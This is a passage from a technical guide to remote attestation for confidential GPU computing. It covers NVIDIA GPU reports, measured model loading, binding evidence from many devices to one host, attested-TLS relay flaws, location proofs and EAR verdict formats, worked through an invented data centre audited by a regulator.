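A passing report shows that NVIDIA made the GPU, that the GPU started with firmware NVIDIA has published values for, and that it is set up for confidential mode. The verdict also includes whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was off.

The list in *GPU Claims* has no entry for weights, prompts or programs. If A3 ran the approved model and A4 ran a forbidden one, both could produce reports with identical measurements. For the regulator, this is the main limitation of GPU attestation. A GPU is a general-purpose machine, and its report covers the machine's state but not the work it is given.

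The report also doesn't cover the kernel driver, although the term "driver" measurements suggests that it does. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified NVIDIA driver and finding that verification still passed. A reply explains that these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver itself. If the VM loaded a malicious driver, the host could obtain the session keys and decrypt the hospital's records on their way to the GPU, and all sixteen GPU reports would still pass. The VM's own measurements must therefore cover the driver. One way to do this is to put the driver in a read-only file system that the kernel checks.

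A GPU report also doesn't show whether the host reassigned the GPU to another VM during the night. The SPDM session may help, because a new session requires a reset, which deletes the old session's keys. If a measured driver recorded every new session, a record with just one session from evening to morning would be good evidence that no other VM had used the GPU in between.

### Measuring the model in the VM

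Since the GPU doesn't report which weights it holds, software in the confidential VM has to measure them on the way in. The measured loader from the earlier example could do this in four steps:

1. It reads the weights from disk into the VM's private memory.
2. It hashes that copy.
3. It extends RTMR3 with the hash on an Intel machine, or a virtual TPM on an AMD machine.
4. It sends the same copy to the GPUs through the encrypted session.

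The loader must send the same copy of the weights that it hashes. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again to send it, the host, which controls the disk, could supply the approved weights for the first read and different weights for the second.

The hash of the file usually won't match anything in a GPU's memory. A server with eight GPUs may divide a large model among them, and may convert its numbers to a more compact format. Only the loader's code connects the approved file to what each GPU holds, so the auditor has to read that code as carefully as the checker's code. Programs in the VM can also overwrite the GPUs' memory later, so the auditor needs an image in which only the approved model server can send work to the GPUs.

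Encrypting the model helps the developer more than the regulator. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes releasing secrets such as a model's decryption key to a VM only after the VM and the GPU have passed attestation. The developer then knows that the weights can be read only inside an approved VM. But the operator can load a different, unencrypted model without a key, so the key's release doesn't show the regulator that only the approved model ran.

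### What outside researchers could check

All of this assumes that confidential mode works as NVIDIA describes, which outsiders can only partly check. Gu and colleagues tested what a hostile host could see and change, using one H100 assigned to a confidential VM on an AMD server.

The researchers first scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, making about four million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which suggests that the firewall hides most registers, but 1,042 fields returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether leaving these fields exposed is safe, and they asked NVIDIA to explain.

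They then examined six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU. The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so both sides place encrypted data in a shared area that the host can also read. The researchers found several weaknesses:

- The driver's commands to the GPU System Processor are encrypted, but information about the command queue isn't. By changing the queue's position markers, a host could reorder, repeat or drop commands.
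- Large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so timing can reveal their size.
- Commands to wipe GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signal that a wipe has finished has no protection, so a host could tamper with it.

The researchers describe the overall effect as a leak of information about the computation and a partial loss of integrity, which falls short of making a GPU run a different model. They could say least about the most important route, CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, which moves the weights and the users' data. Much of CUDA is closed-source, so they could observe which keys it fetched but had to speculate about how it used them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Their tests used drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so newer versions may behave differently.

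NVIDIA also leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted, because it considers memory inside the chip package safe from everyday physical attack tools. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The hospital may accept that risk when it rents GPUs from a reputable cloud provider. The foreign agency has more reason to worry, because the operator it is checking owns the building and the chips.

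### From one GPU to a rack

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, usually through switches. At first, a confidential VM could use only one Hopper GPU. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs in a server to a single VM, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs.

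NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode to improve performance, so anyone who can tap an NVLink connection or take over a switch may be able to read or alter the data passing through it. Attestation in this mode therefore covers the server's four switches as well as its GPUs. If servers A and B used this mode, the example would have eight more attesters, and a node that appraised only the GPUs would miss a compromised switch.

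Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic, using dedicated hardware, for up to eight GPUs in one VM. The feature arrived some time after the chips. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs and learned that support would come in a later release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with the 590 driver. For a single GPU, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same steps and result format as for Hopper.

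Blackwell should also eventually stop needing the shared memory area. Under a newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a VM can check a device's evidence and then let the device read its private memory directly over an encrypted connection. The processor, the GPU and the system software must all support this. Gu and colleagues note that the 590 driver still used the shared area on both generations, and that Linux gained initial support for the encrypted connection in February 2026.

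NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says that system builders are in full-scale production. The CPUs are also NVIDIA's, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that they have their own confidential computing. A relying party has to trust both NVIDIA and either AMD or Intel when it uses an H100 server, but it may have to trust only NVIDIA with a Vera Rubin rack. That would simplify appraisal but leave no second manufacturer whose evidence could expose a problem with the first.

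Researchers have also designed confidential computing for other accelerators. Gu and colleagues cite work on Graphcore's IPU and on neural processing units, where designers generally have more freedom to change the hardware. NVIDIA's certificates and manifests would not work for these chips. If server B had accelerators from another maker, the central node would need that maker's root certificate, report format and reference values. Without them, it could support the operator's claim for server A at most.

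### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

NVIDIA offers GPU attestation only in confidential mode, so the operator would have to run all sixteen accelerators in that mode to support its claim. Whether the operator agrees may depend on how much the mode slows the accelerators down.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same hardware, disks and model files, once with confidential mode on and the VM protected by TDX, and once with neither. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai.

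| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | 1.5% less throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | 2.8% and 3.6% less, in two sessions |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers | 14.4% less |
| Serving a small model on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% less |
| Serving a larger model on one GPU, modified software | median 1.2% less, worst case 6.5% |
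| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | about 10% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | each step takes 24% longer |

In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and the processor may send the GPU many separate jobs for each step. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each job. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one B200 handling eight requests at once took 4.51 milliseconds per step normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. vLLM was sending about 185 jobs per step, which at 12 microseconds each would add about 2.22 milliseconds, close to the measured difference of 2.28.

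Software can avoid much of this by bundling the jobs. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the jobs separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle. The 34% to 39% loss occurred instead because confidential mode forced the GPU to wait while each new token went back to the processor. Moving that transfer to a separate worker removed most of the delay.

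With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can reduce but not remove. In tests, it lowered bandwidth by about 10% to 18%, which matters most when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, as they do in training or when processing a long prompt. Spreading a model over fewer GPUs can help. MiniMax-M2.7 kept 94% of its eight-GPU throughput on four GPUs, with about half the percentage overhead.

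These figures come from one server, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise in single runs at about two percentage points, so small differences between individual runs mean little. NVIDIA's own test of the newer B300 gives similar results. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5% across fourteen configurations, and by more than 2% in twelve of them, although NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance. An operator that serves a model with up-to-date software could reasonably plan for a loss of a few per cent, but one that trains models should expect more.

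NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up that doesn't slow individual requests. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or VM start-up takes, but they found that copying data to a GPU was about fifteen times slower in confidential mode, at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At those rates, loading 140 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU would take 40 seconds instead of about three. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it would add up if the auditor required frequent restarts from a measured image.

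## Tying evidence from many devices to one machine

Suppose the operator of the invented data centre keeps eight spare accelerators in a warehouse. Server A's own accelerators have outdated firmware and would fail appraisal, so when the central node sends a nonce, the operator forwards it to the warehouse. The spares sign reports, which the operator returns together with server A's own quotes. All the signatures verify, the measurements match reference values, and the nonces are correct, but none of this evidence comes from the accelerators in server A.

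A policy that lists the sixteen permitted chips would reject the spares, but it wouldn't detect that A5 to A8 are now in a third server, or that both servers have moved to another city. Sixteen genuine GPU reports and two genuine host quotes show that eighteen devices are healthy, but not that these GPUs serve these hosts or that any of the devices is in the declared building.

### Composite devices and the lead attester

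RFC 9334 defines a composite device as one made of several attesters, all of which a verifier has to appraise. Its example is a large network router with several slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, but only the main slot, called the lead attester, can communicate with the verifier. The lead attester collects the other slots' evidence and sends it with its own.

*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, distinguishes several arrangements because RFC 9334 doesn't specify whether each part signs its evidence or where the appraisal happens. In older computers, the lead attester could read an expansion card's memory directly and measure the card itself. This doesn't work for a modern GPU, because the GPU's firmware handles such reads and could return whatever values the lead attester expects. The lead attester instead takes the GPU's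 own signed report. It can relay that report unread, or appraise it and include the verdict in its own evidence.

The verifier also has to check how many parts there are and how they are attached. Richardson and colleagues compare this to inspecting a car. A car with only three wheels is unsafe to drive even if each wheel is good, but a fifth wheel is acceptable if it is in the spare holder.

On each server in the example, the confidential VM would make a good lead attester because it has an encrypted session with every GPU assigned to it and can put data of its choice into a hardware-signed quote. The draft doesn't specify how a lead attester should tie the reports together. One option it mentions is a signature over a nonce that all the parts share, but the operator with the warehouse would have passed that test by sending the nonce to the parts in the other building.

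### How Omega binds a GPU to its host

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a stronger link. Their system, Omega, runs AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, inside a confidential VM on an AMD server with an Nvidia H100. It links the GPU to the VM as follows:

1. While the VM starts, software that the boot process has measured checks the GPU's report and opens an SPDM session with the GPU.
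2. A user sends a nonce.
3. The software generates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange. It then requests a report from the AMD Secure Processor, supplying the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the public key as report data.
4. The user receives the AMD report, the GPU's report, the public key and the virtual TPM's measurements, and checks that they all agree.
5. The user completes the key exchange and encrypts all later requests with the resulting key.

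The report data field has only 64 bytes, so three values of 32 bytes each wouldn't fit side by side. A designer could hash them together instead. For server A, with nonce n, GPU reports g1 to g8 and public key k, the field could contain

`SHA512(n || H(g1) || H(g2) || ... || H(g8) || H(k))`

which is exactly 64 bytes long. The verifier receives the reports and the key separately, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed field. Each element prevents a different substitution.

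| Element | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| Nonce | send a saved host report from before a change to the VM |
| Hash of the GPU's report | replace a failing GPU report with a good one from another GPU |
| Hash of the public key | substitute its own key and read what the user sends |

If the operator replaces A3's report with one from the warehouse, the hash no longer matches. The operator would need a new quote containing the spare's hash, but only software inside the VM can choose a quote's report data. Omega's software would have to check the spare and open a session with it before requesting that quote.

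The hash alone proves only that something in the VM put it there. A badly written image might accept GPU reports from the host without opening a session with the GPUs, and its quotes would have the same format. The launch measurement therefore has to match an image whose code makes these checks, including a check that the same GPU signed the report and set up the session. Bodea and colleagues assume that software behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, and exclude physical attacks.

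The central node's policy would also have to state how many GPUs each server should have, because a hash over seven reports verifies just as well as a hash over eight. The node would also need a rule to ensure that the GPU reports are new. Omega checks the GPU during start-up, before the user's nonce arrives, so the nonce shows only that the host's report is new. For each check, the node could have the VM collect new GPU reports using the same nonce as the host's report.

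### Tying the evidence to a connection

The hash of the public key matters because a relying party usually exchanges data with the machine after checking the evidence. The developer may send the key that decrypts the model's weights, and the hospital may send patient records. If the evidence describes the VM on server A but the connection ends at another machine, that other machine receives the secret. The auditor's checker reads a log over the connection, and a log from the wrong machine could support a false claim. A signed receipt doesn't need this protection because its signature stays valid over any connection.

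Most internet services protect connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the opening handshake, the two ends agree on keys and the server presents a certificate for its name. The certificate doesn't show what software the server runs, and a compromised server can still present a valid one. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection.

Mihalcea's (2026) draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, lists goals for a protocol that integrates attestation. The evidence should be tied to the current connection, to prevent an attacker from presenting valid evidence from a different one (a relay attack). It should also include the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, to prevent the client's connection from ending up at a different machine from the one intended (a diversion attack). Attestation should complement the server's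 ordinary certificate, because a healthy machine may still be the wrong machine.

An IETF draft, *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), classifies designs by when attestation happens. The server can prepare evidence before the handshake, send it during the handshake, or send it afterwards over the established connection. Sending it during the handshake lets the client refuse a bad server before any data flows.

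However, researchers found that this approach doesn't guarantee that the evidence is tied to the connection. Sardar (2025) analyzed one design that attests before the handshake and one that attests during it. Both protected the integrity of the evidence and the secrecy of the keys, but neither tied the evidence to the connection at any of the three levels tested. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyzes seven ways to make the link during the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None of the seven reliably tied the evidence to the key that encrypts the application's data. A client could therefore accept genuine evidence from one machine while communicating with another.

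The analysis assumes that an attacker has a short-lived key that the VM uses for its connections, but the attacker doesn't need physical access. A VM that keeps this key secret would not be exposed in the same way. But as Sardar and colleagues point out, a quote can authenticate a value in the report data without showing how the VM generated the matching private key or whether anyone else has a copy. Omega isn't among the systems they list and uses its own key exchange instead of TLS, but it also relies on a nonce and a public key. Its link would also depend on the measured software generating the private key securely and keeping it secret.

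The vulnerability affected systems in use. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Cocos AI and Privasys also published advisories. The vulnerability received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable.

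In response, the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its affected implementation on 22 July, and an affected IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. The IETF already had a working group on the problem. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that binds attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection, with formal analysis done while the standard is being written. IETF's *SEAT* notes describe one candidate that uses exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature, to carry the evidence.

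The group hasn't settled on a design. A successor to the withdrawn draft keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later round may prevent relay attacks, but they see no reason to keep the earlier one. After the handshake, both ends share a secret that can link the evidence to the connection, and most uses need repeated attestation anyway. Their case looks strong for the central node, which has to request new evidence from the VMs throughout the night.

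*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch for services that operators can't easily rewrite. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary key for a connection came from inside the confidential VM, and it holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It requires no changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates.

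### Proof of Cloud

None of this evidence shows where a machine is. Location matters because AMD and Intel exclude active tampering with the hardware from their threat models, and researchers have carried out such attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000. Network delays can give a rough position, but the measurements are noisy. Satellite positioning needs extra hardware.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use the company that runs the data centre as a witness. The company certifies the TPM in each of its servers. A verifier that can tie a VM's quote to one of these TPMs then has the company's word that the VM runs in its facility. Their protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), comes in two versions. In the stronger one, a customer rents a whole server and installs the host software:

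1. The server's TPM records the firmware and host system as they start. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology also records the hypervisor and the virtual TPM's program, in PCRs 17 and 18.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers have the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its Intel quote.
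4. The verifier checks the nonces and both certificate chains, compares the hashes, and checks that the virtual TPM's registers agree with those in the Intel quote.

The last comparison works because the virtual TPM and Intel's hardware record some of the same events. For example, the VM's kernel appears in PCRs 2 to 5 and in RTMR1. AMD's reports have no run-time registers, so the protocol would need an extended report to work on AMD hardware.

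Matching register values don't identify a machine, because servers running the same software have the same values. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the TPM's certificate and a hardware identifier in Intel's quote to tell machines apart. As an extra precaution, the central node could keep a list of which processor belongs with which TPM, drawn up by a trusted person when the servers were installed.

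In the weaker version, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and its certificates, so the link depends on the company's honesty. At the time of the study, only Google Cloud offered what both versions needed on Intel hardware.

#### What the proof assumes

The protocol treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the network as hostile. Its security depends on the chip makers being trustworthy, on the data centre company certifying its TPMs correctly and not tampering with the machines, and on nobody having compromised a server before delivery. Rezabek and colleagues justify trusting the company on economic grounds, since it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by physically attacking a customer.

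Under these assumptions, they prove that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the VM and the TPM that attests to it are on the same physical platform. They define an ideal confidential VM that always reports its location correctly, then show that no outside observer could distinguish this ideal VM from an ordinary confidential VM running their protocol, even if an attacker controls the host's software. An attacker who relays requests to a TPM elsewhere would fail, because the registers wouldn't match or the sealed key wouldn't work. The theorem doesn't cover an owner who opens the server, because it assumes this doesn't happen.

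#### What the checks cost

Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times. A quote took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. Intel's attestation took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local server, and comparing the registers took about 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, which matches the faster figures. The slower figures add up to about 1.85 seconds, which may be closer to the time the stronger version takes. Either delay would be negligible for a node that checks two servers every few minutes.

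#### Whose word it is

Intel offers a simpler alternative called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The data centre company signs a statement that a machine with a certain identifier is in its inventory, and Intel's hardware puts the same identifier in the machine's quotes. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares the two methods. Intel's is easier to adopt but, unlike DCEA, provides no evidence about the hypervisor. With either method, an operator could carry a certified machine out of the building and still pass. Under Intel's method, this would work until the statement expired or the company updated its inventory.

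In the invented data centre, the operator owns the building, so the foreign agency would have little reason to trust the operator's certificate. It would want a certifier that both states accept. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for machines outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. *TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a related approach, proving that a machine belongs to a trusted organisation where physical attacks aren't feasible. This also helps against diversion, because a connection sent to the wrong machine still reaches one that the organisation protects.

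### One verifier or several

Server A alone produces evidence in three formats, from its processor, its TPM and its GPUs. In the IETF draft *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubt that one verifier can always handle such a mixture. A data centre might add thousands of devices of a new type, and a maker might not want to reveal its reference values to an outside verifier. Perhaps no single organisation has the knowledge or money to appraise everything.

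The draft describes two ways to divide the work among verifiers. In a hierarchy, a lead verifier splits up the evidence, sends each part to a specialist verifier, and combines the signed results. In a cascade, the evidence passes along a chain, and each verifier appraises the parts it can and forwards everything to the next. The last verifier combines the results, which then return along the chain.

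| | One verifier | Hierarchy | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives all the evidence | the verifier | the lead verifier | every verifier |
| Checks that evidence is fresh | the verifier | the lead verifier | the first verifier |
| Relying party has to trust | the verifier | the lead verifier and its choice of specialists | every verifier |
| Damage from one compromised verifier | false verdict on anything | false verdict on anything if it is the lead, or on one part if it is a specialist | false results, delays or leaks |

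A cascade would suit the example poorly because each maker's verifier would see the evidence about every other maker's devices. In a hierarchy, the central node would be the lead verifier. Deshpande and colleagues call a compromised lead verifier a single point of failure and recommend that others be able to audit it. They also want verifiers to attest to each other before exchanging evidence.

When separate services appraise each device, it is easy to miss the links between devices. Nvidia's service could correctly approve a report from a spare GPU in the warehouse, and Intel's could correctly approve the quote from server A. Neither service would detect that the hash in the quote belongs to a different GPU report. Richardson and colleagues therefore distinguish a verifier that appraises one component from a verifier that examines how the components fit together. The central node can delegate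 the appraisal of every component, but it has to examine how they fit together itself. It should also require each specialist verifier to include in its signed result a hash of the evidence it appraised, so that nobody can attach a good result to the wrong device.

The choice also affects which code the hash in a receipt covers. If the node contains the rules for every device, the hash covers all the code that produces the verdict, but the auditor has more code to read and the node needs an update whenever a maker changes its format. If Nvidia's service appraises the GPUs, the node can be smaller, but its hash doesn't cover the service's code.

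## How a central node turns evidence into a verdict

The central node in the hypothetical data centre holds evidence in several formats from all twenty attesters, and the five relying parties need one verdict. The node reaches it by appraising the evidence, which is mostly routine comparison. Deciding what a partial failure means and how long the verdict remains valid is harder.

### The appraisal, step by step

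Before it starts, the node needs a list of the devices it expects, its own copies of the makers' root keys, current reference values and an appraisal policy. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a fresh nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to both servers.
2. It checks that exactly one report has arrived from each device on its list, within a deadline.
3. It checks that each report's signed data contains the nonce, either directly or inside a hash that the node can recompute.
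4. It verifies each signature and follows the certificate chain up to its own copy of the maker's root key.
5. It checks the makers' revocation data for every certificate on the chain.
6. It compares firmware versions with the policy's minimums and, for AMD's reports, with the versions in the certificate.
7. It replays the event logs and compares the measurements with the reference values.
8. It checks security settings, such as whether debugging is off, and the links between devices. For server A, it recomputes the hash over the nonce, the eight GPU reports and the VM's public key, and compares the result with the report data.
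9. It gives each device a verdict and combines the twenty verdicts into one.
10. It runs the auditor's checker on the night's records and signs a receipt with the results.

A program can do some of these steps in a different order, but it can't skip any. A matching nonce means nothing until the program has verified the signature, because anyone can write the right nonce into an unsigned report. Even a valid signature means little without the version check in step 6, as the audit of WhatsApp's system showed.

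As Birkholz and colleagues note, a policy can also check one value in the evidence against another. Step 8 does this for the links between devices.

They also specify that a relying party treats a device as non-compliant by default, until an authentic result satisfies its policy. The node should likewise fail a device if a report is missing, a revocation server doesn't answer or a format is unfamiliar.

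### One failing accelerator

Suppose accelerator B6 reports a firmware hash that isn't in NVIDIA's manifest. Its nonce is correct and its signature verifies, so it passes every check up to step 7 and then fails. The other nineteen attesters pass every check.

The operator can't hide this, because step 2 would catch the omission of B6 and step 8 would catch the substitution of a healthy spare's report.

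The node could report that 95% of the devices passed, but B6 alone might be enough to run a forbidden model. A draft standard from the IETF uses a stricter rule. Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, define a format for verdicts called EAR, which sorts devices into four tiers:

| Tier | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | the verifier makes no claim |
| Affirming | 2 | the verifier vouches for the device |
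| Warning | 32 | the verifier has found a problem that may matter |
| Contraindicated | 96 | the verifier considers the device untrustworthy |

If a receipt gives an overall status, that status can't be better than the worst device's. Apart from "none", a higher code means less trust, so the best status the node may give is

`max(s1, s2, ..., s20)`

where s1 to s20 are the codes of the twenty attesters. With nineteen 2s and one 96, the result is 96, and the whole data centre is contraindicated.

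The node may also give a worse status than the rule requires, and would have to if every device passed on its own but a link between two of them failed.

An overall status leaves out a lot, so EAR also requires a separate entry for each device. The entries for B5 and B6 might look like this:

```
"B5": { "ear_status": "affirming",
        "ear_trustworthiness_vector":
          { "instance-identity": 2, "hardware": 2 } },
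"B6": { "ear_status": "contraindicated",
        "ear_trustworthiness_vector":
          { "instance-identity": 2, "hardware": 97 } }
```

Another field can list which accelerators belong to which server. If the hospital's records went only to server A, the hospital could rely on server A's entries alone, but the regulator would need the entries for both servers because the operator's claim covers both.

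The receipt shows only that the evidence doesn't support the claim, not that the operator ran a forbidden model. B6 might have failed because NVIDIA had released new firmware whose manifest the node hadn't fetched yet. The auditor would have to find out the cause.

### Eight numbers for each device

The vector in those entries comes from a companion draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). The draft defines eight categories in which a verifier can judge a device from any manufacturer. The verifier gives at most one number per category.

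| Category | What the verifier judges | One possible value |
|---|---|---|
| instance-identity | whether this is a known individual device | 97: unknown, but it should be known |
| configuration | settings that affect security | 32: exposes known vulnerabilities |
| executables | programs and scripts loaded into memory | 33: some are unrecognised |
| file-system | files in chosen directories | 32: some are unrecognised |
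| hardware | the chip and its firmware | 97: unrecognised, but it should be recognised |
| runtime-opaque | who else on the machine can see the device's memory | 32: hidden from other VMs but not encrypted against the machine's administrator |
| storage-opaque | how the device protects stored secrets | 96: some are unencrypted |
| sourced-data | where the device's input data comes from | 32: from a source without attestation |

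Values from 2 to 31 are affirming, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 are contraindications. Values below −1 are for reasons outside the standard. A 0 means the verifier makes no claim, a 1 means it couldn't interpret part of the evidence, and a −1 means the verifier itself malfunctioned. In any category, 99 means the evidence failed its cryptographic checks.

If several values apply, the verifier has to choose one from the worst tier. If B6 had a known vulnerability as well as unrecognised firmware, its hardware value would still be 97. With only the vulnerability, the value would be 32, and the overall status could be a warning. The insurer might accept a warning while the foreign agency refused it.

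In the "executables" category, 2 means that only approved code was loaded during and after boot, and 3 means the same for boot only. Both values are in the affirming tier, so a relying party that reads only the tiers could miss the difference. An AMD launch digest alone might justify a 3, but the claim about the whole night needs something like the measured loader, which could justify a 2. The regulator's policy should therefore require a 2 for both confidential VMs.

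Missing categories can also mislead. In one of the draft's examples, a confidential workload has the status "affirming" although its vector covers only its identity. The verifier might have had no reference values for the workload's code, and Fossati and colleagues leave the relying party to complete the appraisal. Similarly, all sixteen accelerators could have the status "affirming" without anyone having checked which model they ran, because their reports don't cover the model. A relying party should list the categories it needs for each type of device and reject any receipt that omits one.

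It should also reject values that the device couldn't support. Voit and colleagues give the example of a machine with only a TPM, for which a verifier could hardly confirm that running programs are hidden from the host.

EAR has no standard field for the auditor's claim about the night, so the node would have to add one as an extension. Under the draft, though, receivers are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognize. If every device passed but the checker found a forbidden model in the log, an insurer with older software might see only that all twenty devices were rated "affirming". The node could avoid this by refusing to issue an ordinary device receipt when the checker's result is negative.

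The remaining fields include the time of issue, an optional expiry time and identifiers for the policies the node applied. Another field is for the verifier's software build, but it contains only text that the verifier supplies. Voit and colleagues don't require a verifier to prove how it arrived at a value, so a relying party can't tell from the values alone whether the node checked the evidence.

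### Five relying parties and one node

Working separately, the five relying parties would make 100 appraisals per round. A check every ten minutes over a twelve-hour night would take 72 rounds, so they would make 7,200 appraisals, and the devices would have to sign a new set of reports for each party's nonce. The central node would make 1,440 appraisals over the same night.

Voit and colleagues point out that a relying party that sends evidence to a verifier for appraisal also has to wait for the answer before it can act. With a receipt, it only has to check a signature and apply its own policy.

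The relying parties would also find it harder to stay consistent without the node. When NVIDIA published a new manifest, some would install it before others, and for a few days they could reach different verdicts on the same accelerator. The node lets them all depend on the same reference values. If they want different rules, it can apply several policies to the same evidence.

However, a mistake in the node misleads all five parties, and an outage leaves them all without new receipts. Adding a second node reduces one of these problems but worsens the other. Suppose each node is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other.

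| Rule | Time without a usable result | Nodes an attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a receipt from either node | 0.01% | one |
| Require receipts from both nodes | about 2% | both |

Two governments that distrust each other might prefer to require both receipts, with each choosing one node. Even then, the nodes will have the same bugs if they run the same program.

A relying party with simple needs may not want a central node. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers encrypted deployments on both AMD and Intel machines. Its *Remote Attestation* describes how, on AMD machines, a program in the customer's own environment appraises the processor's evidence against a published policy. The customer relies on an outside verifier only for the GPU. The hospital could work this way, but the operator probably wouldn't send raw evidence to the foreign agency.

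### Checking the node before using it

If the node ran on an ordinary server, the server's administrator could read the evidence, change a verdict before the node signed it, or copy the signing key. Running the node in a confidential VM prevents all three, assuming the processor's protections hold. The operator can then send detailed evidence to the node without showing it to the people who run the node's machine. EAR lets the node include the raw evidence in a receipt, but the node should omit it here because every relying party would see it.

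A confidential VM also lets the node prove what it is. For stronger security, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party appraise the verifier first and accept its results about other devices only afterwards. For the regulator, this could work as follows:

1. When the node starts, it generates a key for signing receipts inside its VM.
2. The regulator sends the node a nonce.
3. The node returns a quote whose report data contains a hash of the nonce and the public key.
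4. The regulator checks the quote and compares the node's measurement with the value for the code it has reviewed.
5. It stores the public key and accepts receipts signed with it.

The five relying parties each make one such appraisal, so the first round takes 25 appraisals instead of 20. Each party has to repeat its appraisal if the node restarts with a new key. A relying party needs to understand only one kind of quote, from the maker of the node's processor, and it checks that quote on its own computer, so no further verifier is needed.

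The data centre's servers can do the same before they send evidence to the node. One side has to present its evidence first, and Birkholz and colleagues note that this evidence must be safe to show to an unverified party. The node is the natural choice to go first, because its quote reveals nothing about the operator's accelerators.

The host can still switch the node off or delay its messages, and it may control the node's clock. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many TEEs can get the time only from outside sources they can't trust. A host that set the clock back could make the node issue receipts with the wrong date. A relying party can guard against this by sending its own nonce when it requests a receipt. EAR has a field for this nonce, and each device's entry has a separate field for the nonce from the evidence.

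The policy and reference values may also come from outside the VM, and an attacker who can change them can get a false verdict from correct code. To guard against this, the node's builder can put them in the measured image, or the node can accept only signed files and put their hashes in the receipt. On Cohere's Intel machines, the signed result includes the policy's name and hash.

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can already attest itself. Cohere describes a feature called Faithful Verification, in which a customer submits a signed result and receives quotes from the SGX enclaves that produced it. This protects the customer if someone takes over the service, but not against Intel itself, because Intel's keys authenticate both the enclaves and the TDX machines they appraise.

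### How long a change can go unseen

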